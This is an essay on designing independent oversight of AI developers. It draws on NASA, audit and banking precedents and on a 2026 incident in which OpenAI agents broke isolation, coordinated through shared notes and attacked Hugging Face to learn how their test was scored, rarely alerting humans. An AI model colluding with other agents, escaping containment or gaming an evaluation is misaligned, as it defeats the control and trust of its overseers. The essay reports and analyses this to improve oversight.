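After the Challenger accident, a presidential commission told NASA to set up a safety office with "direct authority" across the agency, enough staff, and independence from the programmes it checked. NASA opened an office in July 1986, but its head did not get direct authority, and safety staff at the field centres still got most of their funding from the activities they were supposed to oversee. In 1990 the General Accounting Office (GAO) concluded that NASA had no independent and effective safety organisation. NASA had still not centralised the funding when Columbia was lost.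 The commission had asked for the right things, but NASA could treat its recommendation as met once a new office existed.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board was more specific about powers. Its recommendation R7.5-1 called for "an independent Technical Engineering Authority" to take charge of the shuttle's technical requirements. Only this authority could grant waivers, which are permissions to fly when the shuttle does not meet a requirement. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," board member Stephen Turcotte said, as Warwick reported for FlightGlobal. The authority would also decide what counted as an anomaly and independently check launch readiness. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or cost.

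An outsider can test most of this. An auditor could check every waiver issued since the authority opened for any signed by someone outside it, or trace the authority's budget to see whether a shuttle manager could cut it. The recommendation also calls for a "disciplined, systematic approach" to hazards, which is much harder to test because almost any procedure might qualify.

The board's timetable was weaker than its wording. According to the board's summary, published by Spaceflight Now, the changes required before the next flight dealt largely with the physical cause of the accident. NASA needed only a detailed plan for the new authority before it flew again. The board also deliberately left the detailed design of the organisation to NASA. That was sensible, since outsiders rarely know an agency well enough to design its structure, but it gave NASA some room to reinterpret the board's intent.

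### The reports of August 2026

OpenAI published a report on the Hugging Face break-in on 26 August, and METR and Redwood Research published a joint report the same day. The reports are 37 and 91 pages long respectively, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

OpenAI investigated itself for about five weeks, using its own logs and staff. It brought in outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate key findings, but its report has no section by CrowdStrike explaining what it checked. OpenAI concluded that the break-in was as much a failure of alignment (the models not behaving as their developers intended) as of security. Both of these categories are technical, whereas the Columbia board had weighed a physical cause against an organisational one.

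OpenAI asked METR and Redwood for the second report. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the terms. On 29 July, the investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions about which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and why, whether they hid it, whether they worked together, and whether the test itself contributed. OpenAI set the period as 26 June to 13 July, longer than the one Fortune reported, although nearly all the records the investigators saw began on 7 July. The 27 June alert fell within that period, but none of the seven questions concerned how OpenAI's staff responded to it.

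The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They started with about 80 transcripts of agents' work and had about 285 by the end of the first visit. They found that these covered only a minority of the relevant activity, roughly 30 per cent by OpenAI's estimate. After they wrote this limitation into a draft, OpenAI invited them back and provided nearly 1,200 transcripts, some of which they already had. The investigators estimate that the final set covered a little over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the main message board. Outsiders with no legal power can evidently get better evidence if they are willing to report publicly what is missing, at least when the company wants a credible report.

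Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation had communicated, and that about 700 of them joined the attack, mostly to learn how the test was scored. Agents very rarely considered alerting a human. The counts are probably more reliable than the findings about motive. The transcripts were so long that the investigators had AI agents do most of the reading. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and the investigators admit they might not have noticed if it had misled them.

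OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the investigators' text, and it commented on emphasis and tone. The investigators believe that any removal important to their conclusions is noted in the text. They stand by those conclusions, but acknowledge that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders affected some of their drafting decisions. Investigators whom a company could not refuse to admit would have less reason to worry about this.

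| | Columbia Accident Investigation Board | OpenAI | Wijk and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who commissioned it | NASA's head | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Who set the scope | The board, which widened it at Congress's request | OpenAI | OpenAI set the dates and agreed the questions |
| Duration | Nearly seven months | About five weeks | Four weeks, with six days on site |
| Main evidence | Debris, NASA's records, confidential interviews | Its own logs and staff | About 1,300 transcripts, over 70,000 messages and files, talks with nine researchers |
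| Control of the text | The board | OpenAI | The investigators, subject to OpenAI's redactions |
| Decisions by managers | Examined in depth | Mentioned but barely explained | Outside the scope |
| Decisions by top leadership or directors | NASA's leadership examined | No section on directors | Outside the scope |

Neither August report explains the decisions that matter most for governance. OpenAI wrote that cyber evaluations "resumed on July 7" without saying who approved this or what that person knew. It cites review through its governance processes as a check on the repairs, but does not examine whether the board's Safety and Security Committee had heard of the May warnings or should have. About one of the seven pages in its action plan covers incident response. OpenAI wrote that it was still reviewing its response process separately. That review could supply the missing account if an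 outsider gets to read it.

Even the fuller inquiry that METR recommends would leave much of this out. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, it would trace the behaviour to particular training runs and ask whether the developer's planned fixes would work. This could take weeks or months, and METR accepts that a narrower inquiry can establish basic facts sooner. The narrower inquiry would suit a company that trains models continuously, as long as nobody treats it as a substitute for the fuller one.

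### Turning a finding into a test

The finding for 27 June might read: on-call staff established that agents were using a file service to exchange messages and get through the network, advised that the run need not stop, and did not get this information to the leaders who handled the next incident. A weak recommendation based on it would be:

> OpenAI should strengthen its escalation procedures so that warning signs reach the right people promptly.

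OpenAI could satisfy this by circulating a document. It could not fail, because nobody has defined a warning sign, the right people or promptness. A testable version is longer:

> By 31 March 2027, any on-call responder can halt any training or evaluation run without asking the team that owns it. A responder who finds agents exchanging messages or reaching the internet without permission halts the run within 30 minutes and informs the head of incident response the same day, whichever tool raised the alert. Only an executive outside the research teams may approve a restart, in writing, after reading the responder's findings. For six months the overseer checks every real alert of this kind and stages four unannounced drills, at least one at night. The change is complete when the response to every alert and drill meets these terms.

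If staff had followed such a rule in June, the run would have stopped on the 27th, and whoever approved the July restart would have had to read about the message board first. The phrase "whichever tool raised the alert" matters because OpenAI describes its existing 30-minute rule as part of the system that reads agents' reasoning, while the June alert came from a network security tool. In August, OpenAI was still developing the triggers for such security signals.

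With the longer version, responders will sometimes halt an expensive run unnecessarily, and some may hesitate to record a finding that obliges them to stop a colleague's work. The overseer should therefore read the original alerts as well as the cases that staff chose to escalate. The Columbia board used a similar approach when it required the shuttle's mission managers to practise handling highly uncertain emergencies with specialists from NASA and its contractors before the next flight. An outsider can watch such an exercise and see whether the managers call the right people.

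### Lawsuits and candour

OpenAI's lawyers would probably object to an investigation of this kind. California and private plaintiffs are suing the company, the FTC is investigating it, and any of them could quote a frank statement about who should have stopped the run. Engineers who expect their interviews to be used in court will say as little as possible. Companies often respond by having their lawyers hire the technical experts, because American courts generally let a party withhold work that its advisers prepared for litigation. According to OpenAI, CrowdStrike was among the experts assisting its outside counsel. But this protection is uncertain. In 2020 a federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach, because the bank would have needed much the same report even without a lawsuit.

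The objection is serious, but it mainly supports separating the safety investigation from the question of liability. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board did this by offering witnesses confidentiality. Witnesses did not testify under oath, and only the 13 board members and a few authorised staff could freely read their statements. The board left personal responsibility to NASA's management and Congress, and promised to tell both if it found evidence of a crime or wilful negligence. Congress could see the board's other files but had only limited access to the statements, under a special agreement. The drawback was that the public had to trust the board's interpretation of interviews it could not check.

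An investigator hired by OpenAI cannot make the same promise, because a court could order the investigator to hand over the interview notes. The Columbia board worked inside the government, where courts already recognised this kind of confidentiality. A commenter on the LessWrong page for *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior, reasoning* asked for access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air crashes, and for a law to compel it if companies won't volunteer. Federal law bars litigants from using that board's accident reports as evidence in suits for damages. California is seeking orders and civil penalties, so an equivalent law for AI incidents would have to cover more than suits for damages. State attorneys general would have good reason to resist such a broad exemption.

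A narrower rule seems better. It would protect what people tell the safety investigator but leave the logs, restart approvals and board minutes available to any court that could already demand them. California could still use the records to prove that a run continued, and the investigator could learn from the staff why they let it continue. Until legislators pass such a rule, a settlement could provide some of this protection. California could agree not to use the interviews in its own case, but OpenAI's engineers would know that the agreement did not bind other states or private plaintiffs.

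## Choosing an overseer and protecting its independence

Once there is an account of the failure and a list of required changes, somebody has to check the changes. Whoever arranges this must decide what kind of overseer the job needs and make sure the people hired can report bad news without being penalized for it. A company could hire the right kind of firm and still get a useless report if everyone involved knows that next year's contract depends on the report's findings.

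### Auditor, monitor or advisory board

An auditor suits a job where the criteria already exist. If a rule requires staff to halt a run within 30 minutes of a severe alert, an auditor can check every such alert from six months and report how often staff met the deadline. Two competent auditors ought to get nearly the same number. Without criteria, their reports would depend mostly on who wrote them.

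A monitor is better when a problem will take a long time to fix and could return. If OpenAI's on-call staff let the June run continue because they didn't want to annoy colleagues, changing that habit would take months, and an annual visit would probably miss signs that the change was failing. A monitor who comes in every week might notice that staff report fewer alerts after a manager complains about a halted run. However, monitors are expensive, and after a year they may have grown fond of the people they are watching.

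Some questions have no settled criteria, such as how long an agent should work without supervision, or how much a company should know about an escape before it restarts the run. An advisory board can debate these questions and recommend answers, but it would be bad at checking alert logs because its members are usually part-time and have few staff.

After July, OpenAI needed all of this work, but not all at once. A monitor should probably come first, since the new rules are untested and depend on how people behave under pressure. An advisory board could help improve the rules in the meantime, and yearly audits could start once the rules stop changing. The advisers should not become the auditors, because they would be checking their own advice.

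### Six tests of independence

Nearly every prospective overseer will claim to be honest, and most will mean it, so it is more useful to ask what would happen to the overseer after an unwelcome finding.

| Test | Weak arrangement | Stronger arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| **Selection** | The company picks whom it likes | A regulator or court assigns the overseer, or approves the company's choice |
| **Pay** | The company negotiates the fee each year | Somebody fixes the fee in advance, and a fund or a binding order secures it |
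| **Removal** | The company can end the work at will | Only the regulator or court can end it early, for stated reasons |
| **Other business** | The overseer also sells the company advice | The overseer sells it nothing else during the work or for some years either side |
| **Later employment** | Staff can move straight to the company | Staff wait before moving, in either direction |
| **Control of the text** | The company's lawyers edit drafts | The company may correct facts, and the overseer records every change it suggests |

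### The experiment in Gujarat

The best evidence on selecting and paying overseers comes from factories in western India. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with Gujarat's state pollution regulator, reported in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Since 1996, a court-ordered scheme had required highly polluting plants in the state to submit a yearly audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who had to visit three times a year and measure pollutants in the waste water and smoke.

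Many auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements, even though the scheme's rules looked strict. An audit firm could serve the same plant for no more than three years running, and the regulator could strike off an auditor who filed false figures. But plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000.

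The researchers studied all 473 plants in two industrial regions that had to submit these audits. They left 240 plants under the existing scheme and changed four things for the other 233, which they had picked at random:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
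3. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these visits backchecks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the backchecks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also backchecked a sample of plants under the old scheme, without warning the auditors that they might. These auditors had reported that 7 per cent of the plants exceeded the legal limit for particles in smoke, but the backchecks found that 59 per cent did. Most of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where they were unlikely to attract attention. Across all pollutants, about 29 per cent of readings under the old scheme falsely showed a plant as compliant.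 The new arrangements cut false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent, to roughly 5 per cent of readings.

Some audit firms worked under both schemes at the same time, and the same firm reported higher pollution at the plants assigned to it than at the plants that had hired it. This is probably the most important result for anyone choosing an overseer, because it shows that the reform changed what existing firms were willing to report and did not work only by bringing in more honest firms.

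The reform also reduced pollution. About six months after the last audits, pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group than in the other, or 0.11 to 0.14 lower if the most extreme readings are capped. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit hardly rose, probably because owners expected the regulator to act on honest audits only when pollution was extreme. When its inspectors found pollution above ten times the limit, the regulator threatened closure or cut off the plant's power more than 70 per cent of the time, but it did so in under 10 per cent of cases when a plant was only slightly over.

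The researchers tested the four changes as a package, so nobody can tell how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when pay began to depend on accuracy, which suggests that the pay change helped, but every auditor in the reformed group got the new terms at once. The experiment also lasted only two years, and the colleges might have begun to collude with the auditors over a longer period.

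These results should be applied to an AI company with care, because findings about its governance are harder to check than pollution readings. A college can repeat a measurement at the same chimney ten days later, but nobody can repeat the events of the night of 27 June. Governance findings rest on interviews and minutes, and no law sets a numerical standard for how well a company must escalate its alerts. Gujarat also had 42 audit firms in the first year, whereas so few organisations can assess a frontier developer that random assignment would keep selecting the same ones. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's books, and an auditor would surely need time to learn a training cluster too.

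Backchecks should carry over better than random assignment. A second reviewer could read the raw logs for a random fifth of the alerts the auditor assessed and reach a conclusion before seeing the auditor's. A regulator could also arrange a false alarm without telling the auditor, then check whether the audit report correctly describes how staff handled it.

### The Independent Foreclosure Review

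American bank regulators let companies pick their own reviewers on a much larger scale. In 2010 it emerged that mortgage companies had been signing foreclosure papers without checking them. In April 2011 the regulators issued consent orders requiring 14 of these companies to each hire an independent consultant to find borrowers the company had harmed during 2009 and 2010. About 4.3 million borrowers were eligible, and by December 2012 the consultants had more than 800,000 loans to review, according to GAO's *Foreclosure Review* (2013).

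Many lawmakers objected that the banks could hire firms that had already worked for them, according to a Wall Street Journal article reproduced in Better Markets' *GAO* (2014). The consultants' role was also muddled. Stipano (2013), a lawyer at one of the regulators, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), told a Senate subcommittee that the purpose of requiring consultants was to help banks correct their practices. Consultants who are there to help a bank may find it awkward to report how many of its customers it has harmed.

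Unclear guidance may have been a bigger problem than conflicts of interest. GAO found that the regulators gave the consultants overly broad guidance and kept revising it after the work had begun. The guidance left out key details of how to sample the files, and the regulators had no objective way to compare one consultant's methods with another's. As a result, borrowers with the same complaint risked getting different answers at different banks.

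The consultants had charged nearly $2 billion by the time the reviews stopped, according to HuffPost's *GAO Foreclosure Report Finds Bank Regulators Failed To Provide 'Key Oversight'*. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Elijah Cummings put this at about $20,000 per loan, which implies roughly 100,000 loans. In January 2013 the regulators ended the reviews at 11 of the 14 companies. The OCC blamed the mounting cost, said the consultants' original estimates had been far too low, and argued that borrowers would get more from a settlement.

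By 2014 only one company was still reviewing files. The others, including two that had joined later, paid $3.9 billion in cash to about 4.4 million borrowers, according to GAO's *Foreclosure Review* (2014). The payments averaged less than $900 each and did not depend on whether anyone had found that the borrower was harmed. *G.A.O. Report Sees Deeper Bank Flaws in Foreclosures* describes how the regulators negotiated using a preliminary error rate of 6.5 per cent for all the banks. The Wall Street Journal reported that a full review could have brought borrowers another $1.5 billion. That is an estimate for files that nobody finished reading, and finishing them would have cost much more in fees.

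The OCC then asked Congress for wider powers to punish consultants that it requires banks to hire, according to American Banker's *OCC Seeks Enforcement Powers Against Bank Consultants*. Anyone designing a similar review should settle what powers the regulator has over consultants before the work starts. It would also help to have two consultants judge the same few hundred files first, and to find out why they disagree before paying for a review of 800,000.

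### Promontory and the wording of a report

A client can influence a report without asking anyone to lie. Promontory, an American consulting firm that advertised its independence, had worked for the British bank Standard Chartered since at least 2007. In 2010 the bank admitted to regulators that it had engaged in conduct related to evading American sanctions. Its lawyers hired Promontory to review old payments and report on them to the authorities. Promontory earned $54.5 million from this review, and $12.4 million from other work for the bank between 2007 and 2014.

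The New York State Department of Financial Services' *Report on Investigation of Promontory Financial Group, LLC* (2015) uses emails to trace how Promontory changed its wording. The bank's lawyers asked Promontory to stop calling some payments "potential violations", and it substituted a long phrase about payments with a US nexus. When the bank asked whether certain branches had to be named, Promontory removed the names and the payment figures beside them. It kept a timeline for the bank's Jersey business, where potential violations had fallen, but left out the one for Dubai, where they had risen more than eightfold between 2001 and 2004. One analyst wrote that the most important thing was to finish "without jeopardizing our relationship" with the bank.

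Some of these edits can be defended. The bank's lawyers reasonably argued that "violation" was too close to a legal term used by the sanctions office. Zagaris (2016) notes that Promontory disputed the findings and accused the department of overreach. The department was also making a case against the firm, so its examples can't show how often Promontory refused a change. The missing Dubai timeline is much harder to excuse, as is Promontory's failure to disclose two suspect transactions that it found several weeks after submitting a report.

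New York had relied partly on Promontory's work when it settled with the bank for $340 million in 2012. The settlement also put a monitor inside the bank, who found failures in its transaction screening that the bank had not disclosed and New York had not known about. In 2014 the bank paid another $300 million and had to keep the monitor for two more years. The monitor's findings and Promontory's are not directly comparable, because the monitor examined the bank's controls while Promontory had examined past payments.

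Promontory also settled. Under its agreement with the New York State Department of Financial Services, *In the Matter of Promontory Financial Group, LLC*, it paid $15 million, accepted no new work requiring access to the department's confidential information for six months, and promised to document every change it makes to a report for the department at a client's suggestion. This last term imposes almost no burden, and any AI developer could accept it immediately. A published list of OpenAI's comments on the METR and Redwood report would let readers judge whether the comments mattered.

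### Enron and the inspection of auditors

Accountants had faced the same problem a decade earlier. The energy company Enron collapsed in December 2001 after hiding large debts. In 2000, its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned about $25 million from auditing Enron and about $27 million from other work for the company. Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002.

Under the Act, a committee of independent directors, rather than managers, hires, pays and oversees a listed company's auditor. The auditor may not sell the company some other services, such as bookkeeping. If a member of the audit team goes straight to a top finance job at the client, the audit firm must stop auditing that client for a time. The Act also bars company officers from coercing or misleading the auditor. Duflo and colleagues note that three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which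 regulates American stock markets, wanted companies to change audit firms periodically. Congress did not require this, and companies still pay for their own audits.

The Act's larger change was to create the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit corporation that registers audit firms, examines their work and can fine them. It inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and other firms with listed clients at least every three years. Listed companies and brokers fund it through a levy, so audit firms do not fund the body that inspects them.

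PCAOB inspectors pick some of a firm's audits and read the working papers, much as the colleges in Gujarat repeated the readings. They found that auditors had too little evidence for their opinion in 46 per cent of the audits inspected in 2023 and 39 per cent in 2024. Inspectors pick many risky audits, so the average audit is probably better than this. An opinion based on too little evidence may also still be correct.

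Such checks work only if the audit firm doesn't know in advance which audits will be inspected. The accounting firm KPMG recruited PCAOB employees and used their help to get confidential lists of which of its audits the inspectors would examine. KPMG staff then reviewed the working papers for some of those audits. The SEC fined the firm $50 million in 2019.

The PCAOB has been better protected from auditors than from politicians. The Supreme Court ruled in 2010 that the SEC must be able to remove the board's members at will. The SEC removed one chair in 2021 and got another to resign in 2025, both times after a new president took office. In 2025 House Republicans also tried to abolish the board and give its work to the SEC, but the Senate's budget rules stopped them. The board entered 2026 with a smaller budget and new leaders chosen by the SEC.

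### How AI evaluators measure up

The organisations that assess frontier AI would fail several of these tests, mostly through no fault of their own. They have so few potential clients that losing OpenAI would hurt an assessor far more than losing one client hurts an accounting firm with hundreds. Research on credit ratings suggests that this dependence matters. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison by Strobl and Xia of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by those companies and the other by investors. The two agencies' ratings differed more where the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

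Refusing a developer's money only partly protects an assessor's independence, because the assessor also needs access. METR and Redwood worked unpaid in August but still needed OpenAI's transcripts. Developers usually grant access through private contracts and can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026). A company that dislikes a report can refuse to give the same assessors access again.

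People also move between developers and assessors. Paul Christiano, now on the OpenAI Foundation's board, worked at OpenAI and later founded the research centre from which METR split off. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, also worked at OpenAI. These careers don't show that anyone softened a finding, and people who have worked inside a lab know where to look for problems. But an assessor who hopes to join a lab has a reason to judge it leniently. Brundage and colleagues propose waiting periods for moves in both directions, and OpenAI has conflict-of-interest and cooling-off rules for its embedded assessors. Because the field is so small, it seems better to keep individuals from assessing their former and likely future employers than to disqualify whole organisations.

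Critics in the Trump administration have worried about a different bias, distrusting the groups best placed to assess AI because of their ideological leanings, according to Eastland in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*. Many safety reviewers have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out mathematically how to do the most good. Its supporters generally favour slowing AI development for fear that it could cause human extinction. David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, has called outside assessments "pseudoscience".

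Concern about assessors' ideology is reasonable, because someone who expects disaster may read an ambiguous transcript as sinister, just as someone who wants another contract may read it as harmless. Nobody should count on these opposing biases to cancel out. An assessor's beliefs could easily influence a judgement about why an agent broke into Hugging Face, but they would have much less effect on a finding that a run continued for two hours after an alert, which anyone with the logs could check. Excluding everyone with strong views about AI would leave very few people who understand it, so it is better to disclose those views, put people who disagree on the same team, and have a second reviewer test a sample of the findings.

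Brundage and colleagues also want an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the PCAOB, that could withdraw accreditation. Several contributors to their paper work for organisations that would probably carry out the audits, so they have an interest in creating the market, although they are also asking for auditors to be supervised. The PCAOB's history suggests deciding early who could dismiss the new body's leaders, because its findings will sometimes embarrass companies with allies in government.

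### Should developers choose their own assessors?

Developers can make a good case for choosing their own assessor. An assessor who sees model weights or unrepaired security flaws could leak them, and might be easier to steal from than the developer. A regulator new to AI might assign an accountancy firm that can't interpret a training log, though a law can set qualifications, as Illinois's SB 315 does. A strict ban on assessors who have done business with the developer could rule out most of the people who know the work. *Independent Consultants* (Ashton, 2013) makes a related point about banks, which routinely hire consultants without an order from a regulator.

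Letting a developer choose its overseer is also quicker than having a regulator appoint one. OpenAI agreed on terms with METR and Redwood nine days after it learned that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Engineers may talk more freely to people their company has invited than to people a regulator has sent.

These are good reasons to let a developer object to an assessor, but they don't justify letting it make the whole choice. Under section 166, British regulators may approve a company's choice. An AI regulator could go a little further by keeping a list of qualified assessors, letting the developer strike out names for stated reasons, such as a security risk or work for a competitor, and then drawing one from those left. The developer would pay a fixed fee into a fund. The assessor would serve a single term of perhaps three years, and only the regulator could end it early.

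Until a law allows this, a developer could offer most of it by contract. It could let an outside body choose from five assessors the developer finds acceptable, give up the right to cancel, and agree that the assessor will publish a list of every change the developer requests. It could also pay the whole fee into escrow at the start, so that a dispute with the assessor partway through would not save it any money.

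## Settling what the overseer may see

An overseer can be fully independent and still learn very little if the company chooses which documents the overseer sees. The best time to settle access is before the work starts, when the overseer can still turn the job down. After July, the main question about OpenAI's governance was whether warnings reached people with the authority to act on them. Most of the evidence on this question is in ordinary office records.

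### The records a governance review needs

| Evidence | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Board and committee papers | What directors heard about a risk, and when | Whatever managers left out of the papers |
| Risk decisions and overrides | Who approved a run or a restart, and who set aside an objection | Decisions that people made aloud |
| Incident and alert logs | When an alert fired, who opened it and how long the run continued | Why the person who opened it let the run continue |
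| Internal messages | What staff understood at the time and whom they told | Phone calls and private apps |
| Staff interviews | Whether people felt able to stop a colleague's work | Things people have forgotten or would rather not admit |
| Models and training records | What agents did, and whether training encouraged it | What anyone at the company knew about it |

Suppose an overseer investigates OpenAI's alert of 27 June. The log shows when the on-call staff opened the alert, and their messages show whether they told anyone else that agents were leaving each other notes. A written approval for the restart on 7 July, if one exists, might show whether the person who gave it knew about those notes. If OpenAI handed over everything except the messages, the overseer might not be able to tell whether the staff had told nobody or had told a manager who ignored them. Staff who keep quiet probably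 need a clearer reporting rule, but a manager who ignores warnings may need to be replaced.

Staff who know that an outsider will read their messages may switch to phone calls. An overseer can limit this by searching only the incident channels and the messages of the teams involved, for a fixed period. The company can also require staff to record in those channels any decision to let a run continue after an alert.

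The overseer needs enough time to read what it receives. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in, who wrote that the analysis by the AI agents helping him read the transcripts was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. An overseer with a million messages and six days would have to rely on such tools, so an extra month might help it more than another million messages.

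### What access to a model leaves out

Outside assessors have mostly had access to models. OpenAI wrote in November 2025 that it had supported independent tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, published guidance on third-party assessment that explicitly excludes broader auditing.

This kind of access reveals little about governance, as METR's (2026) tests of GPT-5.6 Sol show. OpenAI let METR use two versions of the model remotely and read its unedited reasoning. It also supplied a setup guide and updated answers to a questionnaire. METR published the results on 26 June 2026, before the model took part in the break-in, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post.

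By then, agents in OpenAI's research runs had been leaving each other notes for six weeks. The next day, on-call staff advised letting a run continue after an alert. METR could have tested the model perfectly without learning about any of this. Of the things OpenAI supplied, only the questionnaire, which OpenAI filled in itself, could plausibly have mentioned the notes.

Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that wants state attorneys general to hold OpenAI's non-profit parent responsible, lists decisions that OpenAI's employees made: how to test a model of unknown capability, how to supervise it, what to do when they found agents coordinating to escape, and how soon to resume. Nobody could reconstruct those decisions by questioning the model. The campaign is advocating a position, but its list fits OpenAI's own chronology.

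METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* was broader. The participating companies shared their most capable internal models with METR, along with non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR assessed each company as a whole and planned to repeat the exercise periodically instead of waiting for a new model. This is closer to a governance review, although the companies supplied the information about themselves and approved what METR could disclose.

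### The AI Assurance Levels

Readers of an audit report need to know how much the auditor had to take on trust. Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) in January 2026 to show this. They want auditors to have access to model internals, training processes, records of how the company allocates computing power, governance records and staff interviews, with more access at higher levels.

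| Level | What the auditor assumes | Access | What the auditor can conclude | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Much of what the company supplies is accurate | About what the best outside assessments get now | Mainly what one system is like | Recommended baseline for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | Less depends on the company's statements | More non-public information | How well the company handles risk more broadly | Near-term goal for the leading developers |
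| AAL-3 | The auditor takes still less for granted | The full range of relevant systems and processes | The same, with more confidence | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | The company might be lying | Enough to catch serious deception | That the company has not deceived the auditor in any way that matters | Not yet feasible |

AAL-1 mainly covers a single system, so a review of what happened between May and July would need at least AAL-2. Brundage and colleagues warn against judging a whole company by examining one part of it, and point out that a model can cause harm even if the company never releases it.

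AAL-4 could probably never apply fully to governance. Better technology might prove that nobody altered a log, but it could not prove that two managers never discussed an alert in the corridor. A governance report should state which conclusions rest on records and which on somebody's memory. Brundage and colleagues also want each finding to come with a list of the conditions under which it stays valid. For example, a finding that on-call staff can stop a run might no longer hold when the company reorganises the team.

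### OpenAI's embedded assessors

On 12 September 2026, Sam Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems. The agreements that OpenAI announced on 16 November are narrower. They cover these four organisations:

| Assessor | Task | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models try to undermine their developers' control, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data, monitoring systems and staff | Two reports |
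| Goodfire | Study the inner workings of models to monitor training runs and correct unwanted behaviour | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Some findings, though OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |
| METR | Look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards | Saved versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Findings, after OpenAI's redactions |
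| Transluce | Judge the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December, with a handful of models, selected tests and safety documents | A report on released models only |

METR can set its own priorities within the chosen run. But thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes a footnote in which OpenAI concedes that this scope is "less expansive" than METR's proposal. METR had also asked to analyse internal incidents, giving Hugging Face as its example. The agreed scope doesn't mention this request, which was the part of the proposal closest to governance. OpenAI and METR still have to settle the scope of a second assessment, which covers OpenAI's monitoring.

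Goodfire seems closer to a consultant than an overseer, since it helps OpenAI improve its models and reports mostly to OpenAI's researchers. This work may be very useful, but it should not count as an outside check on the company.

Transluce and OpenAI also plan a longer assessment in early 2027, which would include information on how test results affect decisions to release a model. It would be the first part of the programme to look directly at how OpenAI makes decisions, though they have not finalised the details.

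#### Talking to staff

OpenAI selects the employees whom Apollo may interview. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. An engineer could not privately explain to Apollo why a run continued on 27 June without OpenAI finding out.

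Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. This rule prevents Apollo from printing a rumour as fact, but it lets OpenAI refuse to confirm an accurate but embarrassing account. Apollo may say that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions.

Staff have another reason to be careful about what they tell outsiders. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Balesni wrote that OpenAI had told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). He denies sharing intellectual property. OpenAI said that the three had broken clear policies on sensitive information and that it has never dismissed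 anyone for raising concerns, in a statement quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*.

The public evidence does not show who is right. Either way, an employee who does not know exactly what the three did wrong will probably say less to an assessor. OpenAI could reduce this reluctance by stating in writing which disclosures to an assessor are always safe.

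#### Disputes, conflicts and publication

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the pilot's terms in unusual detail. Transluce can ask for more access during the work, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. It can take a dispute to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, or raise concerns with the committee directly. The committee will also receive the full, unredacted report.

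OpenAI approves the people Transluce sends and can screen them for security problems and conflicts of interest. Transluce accepts no payment for the pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. Transluce controls its text, but OpenAI can have Transluce remove intellectual property and other non-public information. Apollo Research's agreement usefully prevents OpenAI from requesting a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) calls Apollo's right to explain the conditions and limits of its work "meta-transparency".

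Transluce may examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but the worst restriction is that it cannot publish results about that model. If it found a problem like July's there, it could tell the committee but not the public.

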